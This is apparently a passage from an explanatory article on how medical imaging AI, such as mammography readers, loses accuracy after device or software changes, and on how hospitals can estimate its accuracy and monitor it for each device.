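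Google's mammography system also needed a new threshold. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports a test on 115,973 stored mammograms from five services in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The AI had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first human reader. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases without letting it affect care. The new data differed enough from the old to require recalibration. Such a shift can come from the machines, the patients or both.

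### One model, many settings

Upgrades are common enough that a hospital should expect them. In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) collected image headers recorded between January 2023 and February 2024 from 498 X-ray systems in the United Kingdom. The systems included seven models, each with two to seven software versions in use. The model from the Scottish study accounted for 126 of the systems, which had seven software versions and four image-processing versions between them.

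Even machines with the same software version can produce different images. Two Siemens machines with the same model name and software version had different processing settings, one set apparently made for a particular clinic, and their pictures of the same test object had visibly different contrast. The X-ray dose on Siemens machines also ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard. The audit by Mackenzie and colleagues measured settings, not AI performance, so it can't show how many of these differences would change an AI reader's answers.

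Developers' descriptions of their training data can hide the same variety. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (2026) describes a collection of about 40,000 mammography studies, 71% of them from Hologic machines. Only 2.5% of the collection came from the Selenia Dimensions with software version 1.8. Training a model on this collection would expose it to many Hologic images but few like those taken after the Scottish upgrade.

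### Why confidence is a poor alarm

A clinic can't rely on a classifier's confidence, meaning the highest probability it gives to any class, to fall whenever its accuracy does. The classifier calculates this probability from the same image features as its answer, so a misleading feature can produce a wrong answer with high confidence. Training encourages high probabilities for the right answers on familiar images, but it doesn't include a test of the classifier on unfamiliar ones.

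In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained networks to recognize broad categories, such as "dog", and tested them on kinds absent from training. In their largest experiment, built from ImageNet, the training pictures covered 383 kinds in 25 categories, and the test added 3,872 new kinds in the same categories.

On CIFAR-100, ImageNet and BREEDS (a set of tasks based on ImageNet's classes), accuracy was 29 to 40 points lower on new kinds than on familiar ones, but confidence was only 7 to 16 points lower. On a fourth dataset, of wildlife photographs, accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points and confidence by 2 to 4.

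The researchers also distorted pictures of familiar kinds until accuracy fell as much as it had on new kinds. Across four tests of one network, confidence fell by an average of 17.3 points on distorted pictures and 9.9 on new kinds. A smeared lens may therefore affect confidence more than an unfamiliar form of disease does. But confidence fell less than accuracy in both cases. In the ImageNet test, for example, confidence fell by 18.6 points on distorted pictures, while accuracy fell by about 30.

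Standard repairs helped only a little. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. When the constant was chosen on familiar kinds, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on new kinds in the ImageNet test from 21.7 to 17.8 points. Flagging pictures with low confidence did not work well either. A setting that flagged 5% of familiar pictures caught 12 to 16% of pictures of new kinds in three tests and 6% in the wildlife test.

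None of these tests involved a new camera, and most of the networks started training from random weights. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet reduced the miscalibration but did not remove it. The Scottish results are more direct evidence about devices. The upgrade there raised many scores, so Mia rated more women as likely to have cancer.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Specialists' time is expensive, so researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from unlabelled images. The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence, which should match its accuracy if the model is well calibrated on the new images. In the ImageNet test by Su and colleagues, a ResNet-50 had an average confidence of 82.3% on new kinds, but its accuracy was only 60.7%.

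One refinement subtracts the fall in confidence from the accuracy on familiar images. The network was right on 91.0% of familiar images and its confidence fell by about 11 points, so the new estimate is 80%, which is still 19 points too high.

Another refinement, called average thresholded confidence, uses labelled familiar images to choose a cut-off. If the model is right on 90% of them, the tester picks the confidence level that the model exceeds on 90% of them. If the model exceeds that level on 78% of the images from a new camera, its estimated accuracy there is 78%.

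Another approach estimates accuracy by comparing the answers of several models. When two models give different answers for the same picture, at least one is wrong, so less agreement suggests lower accuracy. The simplest version uses the rate of agreement as the accuracy estimate, which can be far too high when models make the same mistakes. For example, D'Amour and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-50 that agreed on 49% of the ObjectNet pictures, while the average accuracy of such copies was 26%.

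A more careful version, agreement-on-the-line, assumes that accuracy and agreement change in the same way between two test sets. Suppose pairs of models agree on 90% of standard images and 82% of new ones. The odds of agreement have halved, from 9:1 to about 4.5:1. If the odds of a correct answer also halve, a model with 80% accuracy on standard images should have about 67% on the new ones. The tester can measure the change in agreement without labels, but would need labels to check that accuracy changed in the same way.

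### When these estimates work

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten methods of estimating accuracy on 29 shifted test sets, using 1,444 trained models. For each set, they measured how well each method's estimates ranked the models, and called the method effective if the rank correlation with true accuracy was above 0.7.

| Test set | Thresholded confidence | Difference in confidence | Agreement | Effective methods, out of ten |
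|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 5 |
| ObjectNet | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 5 |
| ImageNet-C, strongest distortions | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 4 |
| Camera traps, iWildCam | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camera traps, TerraInc | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Lymph node slides, another hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays, CheXpert | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.53 | 1 |

Agreement ranked the models almost perfectly on ObjectNet, but no method worked on either set of camera-trap photographs, which come from new locations. On the two medical sets, choosing the model with the highest agreement score would tend to give one of the worse models. The chest X-ray test covered only women with disease, so accuracy there means sensitivity.

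Yu and colleagues think spurious correlations cause many of the failures, because a model that relies on one can be confidently wrong. When they instead split a set of pictures by object type, which involved no strong spurious correlation, the five methods they tried had average correlations of 0.64 to 0.79.

One method, which measures how far apart a network places its predicted classes, worked well on both medical sets, scoring 0.75 and 0.78. Adopting it on that basis would be risky, because it scored 0.14 on ImageNet-A and −0.85 on a set of online comments, and nobody can tell in advance which kind of result a new camera will give.

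A hospital usually has only one model, and estimates that rank many models correctly can still be far off for any one of them. All the estimates could be 20 points too high, for example, and the order would still be right. A sudden change in an estimate is therefore a good reason to label some images, but the estimate can't replace the labels.

### Monitoring by device

The first step is to log enough about each image to notice a change, including the device's serial number, model and software version, its processing and dose settings, and the AI's version and threshold. AI readers also get updates. Larsen (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, scored 117,709 Norwegian examinations with two versions of one product.

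The processing settings take some work to locate. Mackenzie and colleagues found that manufacturers store them in different header fields, and that one Hologic field held up to 145 separate values. The hospital can save the whole field without understanding every value, and have software send a warning when the contents change unexpectedly.

The next step is to track the share of positive results and the share of refused images on each device. Suppose an X-ray unit handles 1,000 examinations a month and the AI normally recalls 11%. The standard error is about one point, so a reasonable alarm would go off below 8% or above 14%. The lowest monthly rate after the Scottish upgrades was 23.8%, so this alarm would have caught the shift quickly. If a hospital checks two rates a month on 20 devices, chance alone will set off about one false alarm a year. Rates also vary with the patients, so the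 limits should reflect each device's history.

For retinal cameras, it helps to break down refusals by clinic and photographer as well. A very low refusal rate can be a warning sign too.

These rates can show that something changed but not whether the AI's answers are right, so specialists also need to label a random sample of flagged, cleared and refused images from each device without seeing those answers. Suppose the AI flags 600 people on one camera and clears 4,400. Specialists find disease in 120 of the 150 flagged people they check, which suggests 480 among all 600, and in four of the 400 cleared people they check, which suggests 44 among all 4,400. The estimated sensitivity is then 480 out of 524, or 92%. But this estimate depends heavily on the four missed cases, and sampling uncertainty in that count alone gives a range of roughly 81 to 98%. Combining samples from several months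 narrows the range, provided the device hasn't changed in the meantime.

Finally, the hospital should retest the AI before using it with a new device, and treat a software upgrade or a new processing setting as a new device. One way to retest it is to record its answers without showing them to the people who make the decisions. Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues (2024), in *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers*, did this with Mia for eight months at a screening service in Birmingham. They recorded the manufacturer of each X-ray machine, but their published list of recorded details does not include the machine's software version, which a hospital would need to spot an upgrade like the Scottish one.

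A silent run can reveal a changed recall rate within weeks, but measuring sensitivity takes longer. The Scottish data contained only 66 screen-detected cancers after the upgrade, and the researchers had to give Kheiron 35 extra positive examinations to make the new threshold more stable. With retinal cameras, staff can photograph the same patients on the old and new devices. For X-rays, a hospital could keep the unprocessed data from past examinations with known results and ask the manufacturer to process that data with both software versions. This would give a paired comparison without exposing patients to more radiation, but Mackenzie and colleagues note that unprocessed mammograms are rarely stored for long.

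### Failures that monitoring still misses

A rise in missed cancers barely changes the recall rate. In the Scottish data, about 0.8% of the women had a cancer found at screening. If an AI's sensitivity for these cancers fell from 91% to 71%, its overall recall rate would fall by less than 0.2 percentage points, far too little to set off the alarm. An increase in false positives can hide even this small change. The missed cancers may be found only years later, between screening rounds or at the next one.

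Monitoring by device, like any comparison by camera, can't reveal a failure that is the same on every device. If the failure affects an unusual form of a disease, the labelled samples may not reveal it either, because they may contain too few such cases. Someone has to look for that form specifically.

Patients can also drop out before they reach a diagnosis. In Thailand, some patients whose images the system rejected had to travel to another clinic. An image log can't show who never went, so the clinic has to follow up on its referrals to find out.
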